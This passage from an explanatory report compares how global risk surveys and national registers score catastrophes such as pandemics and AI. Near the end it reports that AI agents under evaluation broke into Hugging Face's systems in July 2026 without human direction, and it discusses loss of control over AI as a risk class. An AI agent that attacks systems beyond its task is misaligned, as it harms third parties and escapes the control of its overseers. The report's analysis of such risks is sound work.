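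News seems to have affected the 2026 results too. L'ADN notes that energy risks returned to fifth place among experts during a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, while biodiversity fell to tenth, its lowest position so far. In 2026 AXA also changed its panel, its list of risks and the number of risks each person ranks. L'ADN therefore advises caution about comparisons with earlier years. That caution applies to the most publicised comparison, AI's rise above climate change.

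Events within a few weeks can change how experts answer a survey. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports AXA's warning that tensions in the Middle East, fears about Ebola and hantavirus, and heatwaves in western Europe may have affected the answers to its survey, which finished before the fires and droughts of July and August. The UN closed its survey in April. If it had waited until June, pandemics might have ranked somewhat higher.

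Most survey answers are difficult to score for accuracy because they do not predict a specific result. If an expert rates the severity of a supply chain collapse as 5 out of 7, no later event can show that the right answer was 4. Answers about timing are easier to check. In the UN's first survey, 41% of respondents expected a new pandemic to seriously harm a significant share of humanity within one to seven years, a period that ends in 2031. By the spring of 2027, it should be clear whether the 36% who expected war to have effects on that scale within 12 months were right, if people can agree on what counts as a significant share.

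Even these percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent thought there was a 40% chance of such a war within a year, all of them could sensibly pick a later date, and the results would show that nobody expected a war within a year. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking each person for a probability.

### The publishers' reply

The publishers can answer complaints about accuracy by pointing out that they never claimed to measure danger. The World Economic Forum says its report "does not offer predictions", the UN says its ranking is not a forecast, and AXA describes its results as perceptions.

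This is a fair defence against the charge that the surveys failed to predict COVID-19. It also makes some of the criticisms less important. If AXA wants to know what its own staff are worried about, it makes sense for most of the panel to work there. A researcher studying public support for climate policy may care more about changes in attention than changes in the climate. Brice Teinturier, a senior executive at Ipsos, says climate change fell to second place among experts in the 2026 results because the survey forces them to choose between risks, and that they may be just as worried about it as before.

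But the publishers sometimes treat the rankings as more than a record of opinion. In his preface to the 2026 report, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls its contents "the evidence that must inform our choices". The UN also combines importance with readiness to identify what it calls global vulnerabilities, and in 2024 it presented these as a guide to where governments should act first. A risk can leave that group because respondents have stopped thinking about it, even if the world is no better prepared.

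The surveys are more convincing as evidence about priorities when respondents know something other people do not. An official who has tried to organise a vaccine campaign can usefully judge whether international institutions could manage another one, but probably can't predict when the next pandemic will start much better than anyone else. The UN asks about both readiness and timing, and the answers about readiness may deserve more attention than the ranking that makes the news.

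## How scenarios and probabilities are scored

Survey respondents rate risks in general terms, but emergency planners need specifics, such as how many hospital beds an event would fill and how likely it is in the next few years. Governments usually use scenarios for this, while some researchers ask forecasters directly for a probability.

### The British scales

Officials who compile the UK register score one version of each risk, the reasonable worst-case scenario. They place its likelihood in one of five bands and rate its impact at one of five levels.

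| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

Each boundary between likelihood bands is five times the one below it, so an extra point means an event is roughly five times as likely. This scale separates rare events from very rare ones much better than the UN's seven-point rating does.

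The impact score covers human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. According to the UK government, the most severe consequences across these seven dimensions drive the score. Mild results on other dimensions therefore don't offset a terrible result on one, but a risk that is catastrophic on one dimension may score the same as a risk that is catastrophic on five.

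Officials plot two-year chances for malicious risks on the same grid as five-year chances for the rest, which makes the two groups hard to compare. If the underlying rate is steady, an attack with a 4% chance over two years has about a 10% chance over five, so using five years for every risk would move it from the third band to the fourth.

Scores can change between editions even when the danger stays the same. In 2026, the government raised the impact score for a water infrastructure failure to 5 because further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than expected.

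In an internal risk assessment that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released as evidence, officials also rate their confidence in each judgement. The grid in the government's public guide shows only each risk's position, so readers can't tell a well-supported score from a guess.

### Scoring the pandemic

For example, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the UK's emergency planning, gave hospitalisation and death rates for the pandemic scenario in an earlier edition of the register. Another internal assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, assumes that half the population falls ill, and the 2026 edition keeps that assumption.

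| Step | Assumption | Result for 67 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Count the sick | 50% of the population | 33.5 million |
| Count those who need hospital care | 4% of the sick | 1.34 million |
| Count the dead | 2.5% of the sick | About 840,000 |
| Score the likelihood | 5% to 25% over five years | 4 |
| Score the impact | Catastrophic | 5 |

The scenario is "unmitigated", so these figures describe a pandemic that nobody manages to slow down. The emergency stage lasts at least nine months.

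The likelihood looks high for such a deadly event. A 5% to 25% chance over five years means one such pandemic every 17 to 97 years on average. This scenario would kill 1.25% of the British population, compared with about 0.5% in the influenza pandemic of 1918. Officials may think that air travel and advances in biology have greatly increased the danger. Or they may have estimated the chance of any serious pandemic and assigned it to the worst plausible one, which would overstate the risk.

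The failure of water infrastructure is the only other entry in the pandemic's square on the grid. Such a failure could be dreadful, but it is hard to imagine it killing 840,000 people. The top level of impact has no upper limit, so the grid can't show the difference.

### Expected loss

Multiplying probability by consequence avoids this problem:

expected loss = probability × consequence

For the pandemic, the calculation gives between 42,000 and 210,000 deaths over five years, or an average of roughly 8,400 to 42,000 a year, although the actual number would be zero in most years.

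The same formula can rank a rare global catastrophe above a frequent local one. Suppose a country of 60 million people has a flood every five years on average, and each flood kills 100 people. The country also depends on imported food, which would become scarce after an eruption the size of Tambora's in 1815. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian organisation, estimates in a submission to the Australian government that such eruptions could happen once every 625 years. Suppose the resulting famine would kill 0.1% of the country's population.

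| | Flood | Tambora-sized eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | 20% | 0.16% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 60,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 20 | 96 |
| UK likelihood score | 5 | 2 |

On these figures, the eruption is almost five times worse. The 0.1% is only an assumption, but the eruption would outweigh the flood at any death toll above 12,500, or about one person in 4,800. A planner can consider whether a toll that high is plausible without knowing the exact number.

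Good Ancestors Policy gives roughly the same figure, twenty deaths a year, for heatwaves in Australia, based on 354 deaths between 2000 and 2018. It warns that its comparison of hazards is a sketch, perhaps accurate to within a factor of ten. An error that large could reverse the order in the table.

### How assumptions change the order

Even with agreed data, the ranking of risks depends on choices that most readers of a risk register never see. In a 2023 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson tested this with six invented risks. They varied the scenario (a challenging one or the worst case), the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate (0% or 3% a year) and the decision rule used to turn the figures into a ranking. The order of priority changed in seven of their eight analyses.

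A discount rate reduces the weight of future harm. At 3% a year, a death 50 years from now counts as about 0.23 of a death today. Discounting can change the order of two risks when one is growing, but not when the expected harm of each stays the same every year, because it then shrinks both by the same proportion.

Suppose floods cause 20 expected deaths every year, while a new danger causes one expected death in the first year, two in the second and 50 in the fiftieth.

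| Assumptions | Floods | New danger | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, no discounting | 20 | 1 | Floods |
| 50 years, no discounting | 1,000 | 1,275 | New danger |
| 50 years, 3% discount rate | 515 | 503 | Floods |

The two dangers are the same in every row. A government that looks one year ahead would ignore the new danger, while one that looks 50 years ahead might rank it first. Over very long periods, the discount rate affects the result more than any other factor. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), which models human survival over 1.6 million years, tested only tiny discount rates because rates above 0.0001% gave unreasonable results for some levels of risk.

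Boyd and Wilson also plotted their six invented risks on a grid. Three clustered near the high-priority corner, although one had 20 times the expected deaths of another. Boyd and Wilson propose replacing the grid with a list ranked by expected harm, using an agreed scenario, period and discount rate. Such a list would be easier to understand, but people may never agree on those assumptions. They also propose an open online tool for exploring the assumptions, which seems more useful because anyone could see which risks stay near the top whatever assumptions they chose.

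The Swiss government's method comes closer to what they want, because it converts several kinds of damage into a single sum of money. Jessica Graham, Boyd and colleagues applied it to Australia in a 2025 preprint. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* reports that they put Australia's losses from pandemic risk at about US$4.45 billion and from nuclear war at US$3.58 billion. These must be averages weighted by probability, since an actual pandemic would cost Australia far more. The two figures are strikingly close, given that a country outside the fighting could easily leave nuclear war off its register.

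### Threats with data and threats without

In the American assessment, Willis and colleagues give frequencies for asteroids and supervolcanoes because scientists can study craters, old ash deposits and the orbits of nearby objects. An asteroid about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, hits Earth roughly once a century. One about 3 kilometres across, which could devastate the whole world, hits about once in 10 million years.

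If an impact by one of the largest asteroids would kill everyone on Earth, the expected loss would average about 820 deaths a year, around half the number who die on Britain's roads. Few people would conclude that road accidents matter more than human extinction. The average is correct, but it counts the last death the same as any other and leaves out everyone who would have lived afterwards.

Even for well-studied threats, the consequences are less certain than the frequency. Geologists know that supereruptions happen, but no modern society has experienced one, and Willis and colleagues describe the evidence on their global effects as limited.

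Other threats, such as nuclear war between major powers and engineered pandemics, have no such record. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They did not ask experts for probabilities because they would have had little confidence in the answers. They also thought a single scale would hide more than it revealed, because a frequency from the geological record is a very different kind of number from a guess about what political leaders will do.

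They therefore ask the same questions about each threat: how it could cause harm, what the consequences would be, what people could do, and how good the evidence is. This method, sometimes called a storyline approach, can show where to intervene even if nobody knows how likely the whole chain of events is. For example, a planner can see that better safety procedures would make a laboratory leak less likely without knowing the probability of a leak.

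Willis and colleagues also rate their confidence in what would happen after a catastrophe. They have high confidence that extinction would be permanent, and medium confidence in how societies recover, because there are some historical examples. Their confidence is low for most other steps, such as the path from a catastrophe to the collapse of civilisation. They use "low confidence" to mean that new evidence could easily change the answer, and stress that it doesn't imply low probability.

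Some inventories compare threats by geographic extent and quality of evidence instead of using the usual grid of likelihood and impact. A threat with good evidence is ready for detailed plans, while one with poor evidence needs research first. This is sensible advice, but a minister with a limited budget can't use it to decide which threat to deal with first.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord gave a probability for each threat in *The Precipice*. Each figure is his estimate of the chance that the threat will cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. He counts a permanent collapse or a lasting tyranny as an existential catastrophe, as well as extinction.

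| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human causes | 1 in 30 |
| Other human causes | 1 in 50 |
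| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord attributed more than half of the total risk to AI and almost none to natural causes. He thought an engineered pandemic was over 300 times as likely as a natural one to end humanity's prospects. He called the figures rough and said each could easily be three times too high or too low.

Some of Ord's estimates are easier to examine than others. Willis and colleagues' frequency for supereruptions implies about a 0.7% chance per century, so Ord's 1 in 10,000 suggests that about one supereruption in 70 would be an existential catastrophe, which a volcanologist or crop scientist could dispute. His figure for AI combines judgements about how soon powerful systems will arrive, whether people can control them and how governments will respond, and none of these has a record comparable to that of past eruptions.

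### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Ord's estimates are one person's opinion. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran a tournament to find out what a larger group would conclude. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a good record of predicting events over short periods). According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the plan was for the two groups to work in teams, compete for cash prizes, and end up agreeing.

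A correct forecast of human extinction can't be rewarded after the event, so for the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say. This gives forecasters a reason to take each other's arguments seriously, but it can't show whether the whole group is wrong.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast for the period to 2100.

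| Threat | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the totals. The figures for engineered pathogens come from a separate survey because the organisers feared that open discussion could spread dangerous ideas.

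Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants exchanged millions of words and disagreed most about AI. It describes their failure to converge as a puzzle, since both groups had good reason to persuade each other. Chance doesn't explain the gap either, because the ranges around the two groups' totals for catastrophe don't overlap. They are about 6% to 10% for the superforecasters and about 15% to 28% for the experts, in the version of the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

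The disagreement looks smaller on the British scale. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years, the experts' 20% becomes about 1.4% over five years and the superforecasters' 9% becomes about 0.6%. These fall into neighbouring likelihood bands, and the impact would score 5 in both cases. A catastrophe by this definition kills at least 820 million people, so even the lower forecast implies an expected loss of about a million deaths a year worldwide. A government could reasonably prepare without waiting for the two groups to agree.

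Some of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* in the online reference work Longterm Wiki. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but they had still given it only about a 9% chance.

This miss weakens the superforecasters' case for a low AI risk, which rested partly on the expectation of slow progress. It doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, since a system can be excellent at mathematics without being uncontrollable. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions it could score.

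### Are the numbers invented?

A common objection to figures like "0.38%" is that they are really opinions, though readers may assume that someone calculated them from data. The survey of methods by Beard, Rowe and Fox partly supports this objection. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, summarise its conclusion that no method of estimating existential hazards is perfect and that researchers need to apply the existing ones more openly and rigorously.

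Calculations from data can be unstable too. Boyd and Wilson cite Kevin Kohler's comparison of several national risk assessments. In 2015 Swiss officials put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80, and in 2020 they lowered it to 1 in 1,700 after a new mathematical analysis. Later evidence from tree rings suggests that large storms might be more common than scientists had thought.

Very small probabilities need particular care. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

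P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster, but there is a one in a thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. Multiplying the last two figures gives a one in a million chance of a disaster that the physicists' calculation missed, about a thousand times the risk they published. Ord and his co-authors used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Their argument applies equally to estimates that are too reassuring and to those that are too alarming.

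Officials who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. A government that spends nothing on a threat has in effect treated the risk as negligible, and nobody can challenge that estimate if the government never wrote it down. A word like "unlikely" can mean 30% to one official and 1% to another. A range would convey the uncertainty better than a figure with two decimal places, and the British bands have this advantage because they don't separate 6% from 7%.

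Bands and scenarios can also be used when data are scarce. According to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), 64 experts applied the British method to five AI threats in Australia, although the result is still a structured opinion.

### The extremes that scenarios leave out

The UK government leaves the extremes out of its scenarios to keep preparations proportionate. No county could stockpile enough for every imaginable disaster, and a plan for 840,000 deaths would still help if twice as many people died.

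But most of the expected harm may come from the largest disasters, which officials leave out. According to Boyd and Wilson, officially recorded COVID-19 deaths make up about 95% of all disaster deaths so far this century, so an assessment that left out only the pandemic would have missed nearly all of them. The other 5% includes deaths from several of the worst earthquakes, tsunamis and cyclones on record.

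Scoring only the harm to one country has a similar effect. On the British grid, a "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" is in the same square as heatwaves and all three types of flooding. That may be right for a limited nuclear exchange far away, but it would be badly wrong for a war that filled the upper atmosphere with smoke and ruined harvests in Europe.

Adding higher impact categories would help. Kohler found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top categories that roughly matched the impact of COVID-19, and even these could not distinguish the pandemic from something worse. When Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on nuclear war, they found its upper categories seriously inadequate for a country not involved in the fighting. The European Commission already recommends that national assessments include any risk, however rare, that could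 cost more than 0.6% of national income, and that they ideally look at least 25 to 35 years ahead.

The UK handles part of this problem outside the register. In its response to the COVID-19 inquiry, the government describes catastrophic risk boards, which the Cabinet Office chairs jointly with the department responsible for each risk. The boards now meet more regularly and examine individual sectors' plans in more depth. They may well consider outcomes beyond the published scenario, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

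### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The most damaging criticism of the scenario method comes from the UK's experience with COVID-19. Before 2020, the UK planned mainly for an influenza pandemic. Its 2017 risk register had a separate entry for other new infectious diseases, with a scenario of several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. In July 2024, the COVID-19 inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

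Officials gave influenza one of the highest scores in the register, which was a clear warning about pandemics to anyone reading the grid. But the details of the scenario led to gaps in the plans. Because influenza spreads so quickly, planners treated a very large outbreak as more or less unavoidable and gave little thought to mass testing, contact tracing or closing parts of the economy. Planners in countries with recent experience of SARS or MERS, both coronaviruses, had thought much harder about these measures.

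The government has since broadened the scenario so that it no longer assumes a particular route of transmission. That is an improvement, but the figures have hardly changed. The 2011 influenza plan also assumed that up to half the population would fall ill, and that up to 4% of those people would need hospital care and up to 2.5% would die. A disease that spread slowly and killed a fifth of those infected would need a very different response, with more contact tracers and isolation units and perhaps fewer ordinary wards.

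Two or three contrasting pandemic scenarios would make this mistake less likely. The government's rules already allow extra scenarios, and COVID-19 showed how much planning can differ between pandemics.

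## How AI is listed and classified

AI is harder to place in an inventory than a pandemic is. Compilers mostly disagree about how to score a pandemic, but they have included AI in very different forms. AI could put people out of work, help someone make a weapon, mislead a general during a crisis, or act in ways that its developers cannot stop.

| Inventory | Wording | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
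| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | Separate risk | 30th of 33 over two years, 5th over ten |
| United Nations, 2026 | Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies | Combined risk | 24th of 28 for institutional readiness |
| AXA, 2026 | AI and big data | Combined risk | 1st of 20 among experts, 2nd among the public |
| UK government, 2025 | Impacts from use and capability of AI | Chronic risk | No rank |
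| Stauffer and colleagues, 2023 | AI | Driver of other risks | Not among the ten hazards |
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | AI | One of six threats | Likelihood "deeply uncertain" |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | AI in military decision-making | A single use of AI | One of five risks |
| Horizon scan, 2024 | AI in nuclear weapons systems; generative AI and the loss of reliable information | Particular uses of AI | At least two of 15 entries |

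Some of the gap between first place and 30th comes from these differences in form, before anyone's opinion of AI comes into it.

### An entry of its own

Until 2023, the World Economic Forum's risk survey had a single entry for frontier technologies, including AI. In autumn 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the Forum gave AI its own entry and left quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering in the old one.

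The 2026 report lists AI separately from other frontier technologies. AI ranks fifth for severity over ten years, while the entry for the other technologies ranks 25th over ten years and last over two. A combined entry would have hidden how much more respondents worry about AI than about technologies such as quantum computers.

The Forum defines the risk as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI" for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. This definition is broad enough to include both a chatbot giving one person bad medical advice and a war that starts because of a software error.

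Respondents gave AI an average severity of 3.50 out of 7 over two years and 5.28 over ten. About a quarter of them scored it 5 or higher over two years, and nearly three quarters did over ten. AI climbs more places between the two lists than any other risk, and the difference in its scores is large enough that the climb is not just an effect of closely bunched scores.

AI's low two-year rank is still somewhat misleading, because the Forum lists misinformation and cyber insecurity separately, and these rank second and sixth over two years. They include some of the most immediate harms from AI, such as fake videos and automated hacking, so a respondent worried about AI in the near future could express much of that worry by scoring those two entries highly instead of the AI entry. In its survey for the 2024 report, the Forum offered "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" as a possible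 cause of a crisis in the year ahead, but the misinformation entry in its two-year and ten-year lists didn't mention AI.

About 50 respondents (4%) picked AI as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, which placed it eighth. In the Forum's separate survey of business leaders, who judged threats to their own countries, AI was the top risk over the next two years in three countries and among the top five in 20. These answers don't contradict AI's 30th place in the global ranking, but they do show a good deal of variation that a single rank doesn't show.

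The report's chapter on AI describes what might lie behind the scores. It covers three groups of dangers:

- **Work.** The Forum cites one estimate that changes in the labour market will create 170 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and displace 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. It also cites a much gloomier view, that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%.
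- **Purpose and control.** People might lose skills and a sense of usefulness as AI takes over their tasks. In the extreme case, which the Forum calls the ultimate threat to societies, people gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government to AI systems. This could happen through small improvements in AI, without any sudden leap.
- **War.** An automated early-warning system could misread a missile test and set off a response from an adversary's AI system before leaders had time to intervene. Small groups might also use AI to design biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

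Governments would need completely different policies for these dangers, such as retraining programmes for unemployed graduates and an agreement on military AI to prevent an accidental war. If one respondent gives AI a 6 because of jobs and another does so because of nuclear escalation, the average shows that both are worried but not that they are worried about different things. The Forum could fix this fairly easily by asking everyone who scores AI at 6 or 7 which outcome they had in mind. Its 2023 survey included a follow-up question of this kind for anyone who gave a risk the top score.

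### AI combined with other subjects

The United Nations defines the risk much as the Forum does, as adverse effects, intentional or not, from progress in AI and related technology. The title also mentions frontier technologies, but the only technology the definition gives as an example is generative AI, and geoengineering has its own entry. Respondents were therefore probably thinking mainly of AI.

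A bigger difficulty is that the AI entry overlaps with others. The UN gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples of what AI might cause, and three of these have their own entries among the 28 risks. Someone who fears that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor could reasonably put that under AI, inequality or both.

The UN lists "technology-driven power concentration" as a separate risk, while the Forum's entry on AI leaves this AI-related danger implicit. The category covers the growth of influence and control through technology, particularly by private companies. The distinction is useful because technology that works exactly as intended could still leave a few firms with too much power, and better safety testing would not prevent that.

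In 2024, respondents rated AI and power concentration as almost equally important. AI scored 31.0 and ranked 17th, while power concentration scored 30.8 and ranked 19th. According to the United Nations, 42% expected AI and frontier technologies to cause serious harm within one to seven years, a higher share than for any other risk.

By 2026, the UN found that concern about both had risen sharply. AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America, allAfrica reports. They were already in the top ten in 2024 in two other regions, one covering eastern and south-eastern Asia and the other northern Africa and western Asia. The worry seems to be spreading to more regions, although the scores are too close for top-ten lists to be strong evidence of this.

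Respondents also had little faith in the institutions that would have to respond. Of the 28 risks in the 2026 survey, AI ranked 24th for readiness and power concentration 22nd, according to Xinhua. The 2024 scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, help to explain why. Respondents gave multilateral institutions 4.2 for their ability to spot AI risks early, compared with an average of 4.7 across all risks. They gave them 4.0 for making AI risks less likely and 4.1 for limiting the damage, almost the same as the averages for all risks. Respondents apparently expected international bodies to be slow to notice a problem with AI, but to deal with it afterwards about as well as any other. If they were right, shared monitoring and incident reports should come before a new emergency response body.

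The UN's first report also had four fictional scenarios about the period to 2050. The UN chose a cybersecurity breakdown to represent the technological risks, and none of the scenarios centred on an AI failure. AI appears in them mostly as a useful tool, for example to analyse environmental data or respond to a pandemic, so officials reading them would learn little about how an AI disaster might unfold.

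AXA combines AI with "big data", so the category also covers privacy and the collection of personal information. According to Ipsos, this combined risk rose from fourth to first among experts between 2025 and 2026, and from seventh to second among the public. Among the experts who ranked it as a top risk, 54% said it was emerging rapidly, and only 9% (3% in Europe) thought public authorities were well prepared.

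The title doesn't specify whether people fear intelligent machines or companies that know too much about them. The 2025 results partly answer this question. Risk & Insurance's *The Fragmentation Factor* reports that 43% of experts named advanced AI that threatens human interests and violates human rights as their main concern. That option still combines two different fears, since a government could violate human rights by using facial recognition against protesters without losing control of the technology.

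The rise is probably real, even though AXA changed its panel and its list of risks in 2026. Another insurer, Allianz (2026), found a similar rise when it surveyed companies about business risks. AI ranked second in its January 2026 results, up from tenth the year before, with 32% of respondents choosing it. Allianz asks what could harm a business, which may be a lawsuit or a failed investment, so its ranking isn't evidence about global catastrophe. It does suggest that businesses were growing more worried about AI several months before AXA ran its survey.

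AXA's first place and the Forum's 30th also differ partly because they cover different periods. AXA asks about the next five to ten years, which is closer to the Forum's ten-year ranking, where AI is fifth. The Forum splits climate dangers into extreme weather (first) and critical change to Earth systems (third). If it had one entry for climate change, as AXA does, AI would probably rank fourth.

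### A chronic risk, a driver or a particular use

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, in the same theme as cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. As with other chronic risks, the government is concerned partly because AI could make emergencies worse.

In one example from the guidance for users, criminals use AI to design more effective ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies try to hire more security staff, but too few people have the skills, so many firms remain exposed. The government built this example from three of its chronic risks: AI, cyber threats and skills shortages. A planner can respond to it, for instance by training existing staff, without estimating the probability of an AI disaster.

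The approach suits gradual effects but may be too slow for AI. The government describes its analysis as a snapshot and plans a new edition before the current Parliament ends, which could be as late as 2029. AI capabilities can change a great deal in one year, let alone four.

In their 2023 hazard screening, Stauffer and colleagues treated AI as a driver, something that makes other hazards more likely or more severe. This was partly a result of their method, because the catalogue they screened had no AI entry to vote on.

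In their assessment for the US government, Willis and colleagues gave AI a chapter as one of six threats, but analysed it largely through its effects on other dangers. For example, AI could help someone design a pathogen or leave leaders less time to think in a nuclear crisis. They also considered more direct harm, such as damage to the stability of governments, economies and infrastructure, and the possibility that people would lose power over their own affairs.

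The structure of the American assessment is therefore slightly awkward but sensible. An AI-designed virus could appear in both the AI and pandemic chapters. The repetition does no harm because Willis and colleagues did not add up probabilities across chapters, and it lets a reader who opens only one of the two still find the danger.

Narrow entries, such as the Global Challenges Foundation's on military decisions and the horizon scan's on nuclear weapons systems, are much easier to act on than broad ones. A government can require a human to authorise any nuclear launch, but it's hard to know what reducing the "adverse outcomes of AI" would mean. However, narrow entries leave out most uses of AI because there are so many.

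### Classifications made for AI alone

Researchers and regulators who study only AI divide its risks much more finely than the general inventories do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, has three main classes of risk. *Malicious use* covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. *Malfunctions* covers unreliable systems and loss of control. *Systemic risks* covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy (people's ability to make their own informed choices).

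The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) has a shorter list because its purpose is narrower. It helps developers of the most capable models comply with EU law and names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other serious risks from their own models. Effects on jobs are not among the four, presumably because developers can't test for them in the way they can test whether a model helps with a weapon. EU law on AI doesn't cover systems made exclusively for military use, so the one danger that the Global Challenges Foundation kept in its list falls outside the code.

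Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines six dangers. Weapons of mass destruction and cyber offence also appear in the European code. Chin divides loss of control into sudden and gradual forms, and adds environmental and geopolitical risk. The paper compares the six by characteristics such as who or what causes the harm, whether anyone intends it and how far it reaches, then traces each step by step from the initial hazard to the final damage.

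The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest of these efforts. Its first release, in 2024, contained 777 risks that researchers extracted from 43 earlier frameworks and sorted into seven domains, such as misinformation, malicious use, and failures of AI systems. The researchers also sorted the risks by cause. The source frameworks attributed 51% of them to an AI system's decision or action and 34% to people. Intentional harm (35%) was about as common as unintended harm (37%). These are shares of the risks described in the frameworks, so they don't show which risks are most likely or most serious.

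The next table matches some of these classes to the general inventories and shows which dangers would still be listed if compilers removed the entry for AI.

| Danger | Where AI classifications place it | Other entries that could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons made with AI's help | Malicious use (Safety Report); one of the four risks in the EU code | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons (Forum); biorisks (UN); severe pandemics (Willis and colleagues) |
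| Cyberattacks that use AI | Malicious use (Safety Report); cyber offence (EU code, Chin) | Cyber entries in the surveys and the British lists |
| Manipulation and false content | Malicious use (Safety Report); harmful manipulation (EU code) | Misinformation and disinformation (Forum, UN, UK) |
| Lost jobs | Systemic risks (Safety Report) | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment (Forum) |
| War that AI starts or makes worse | Geopolitical risk (Chin) | State-based armed conflict (Forum); large-scale war (UN); nuclear war (Willis and colleagues) |
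| Too much power in a few companies | Socioeconomic harm (MIT) | Technology-driven power concentration (UN); dominance of global technology companies (UK) |
| Sudden loss of control over an AI system | Malfunctions (Safety Report); loss of control (EU code, Chin) | None |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Systemic risks (Safety Report); gradual loss of control (Chin) | None |

Most of the dangers of AI also appear under other entries in the same inventory, so a single entry for AI largely repeats them. Loss of control is the exception. Every AI classification includes it, but the general inventories cover it only within their broad entry on AI, where it shares a score with unemployment and air pollution from data centres.

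Loss of control over AI is the danger that people disagree about most. Some researchers consider it the most likely cause of human extinction, while others dismiss it as science fiction. Averaging these views and combining the result with opinions about AI's effect on jobs gives a planner very little information about either subject.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. No person had directed these agents to attack the company.

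A break-in at one company is far below any threshold for a global catastrophe, and almost certainly below the UK register's threshold for a national emergency. But an inventory should have a place for the same kind of event on a much larger scale, such as AI agents spreading through the computers that run hospitals or power grids.

Each of the three surveys has two entries that could plausibly cover the event. Respondents to the Forum's survey could file it under AI, whose definition includes unintended consequences, or under cyber insecurity. AXA's respondents would face the same choice between AI and cyber risks. The UN's entry for a breakdown in cybersecurity refers to "widespread and systemic failures", so a single break-in fits the AI entry better, although the larger version would fit both. If concern about such events grew, respondents would probably split it between the two entries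 in each survey, and neither entry would rise as much as it should.

The break-in belongs in the American assessment's chapter on AI. The 2023 hazard screening treats AI as a driver, so it could record the break-in only as a cyber hazard, without showing that the attacker was software. The Global Challenges Foundation's latest list has no entry for it because the break-in involved no military decision. The horizon scan's AI entries on nuclear weapons and reliable information don't fit either.

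The UK government would have to use both of its lists to classify the break-in. It was an event, so in principle it belongs among the acute risks in the register, probably as a cyberattack. The explanation for it belongs in the chronic list, under the capability of AI. The government intends the lists to work together in this way, but that depends on someone noticing the connection between the two entries.

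The government's division between malicious threats and non-malicious risks causes more trouble. There are good arguments on both sides.

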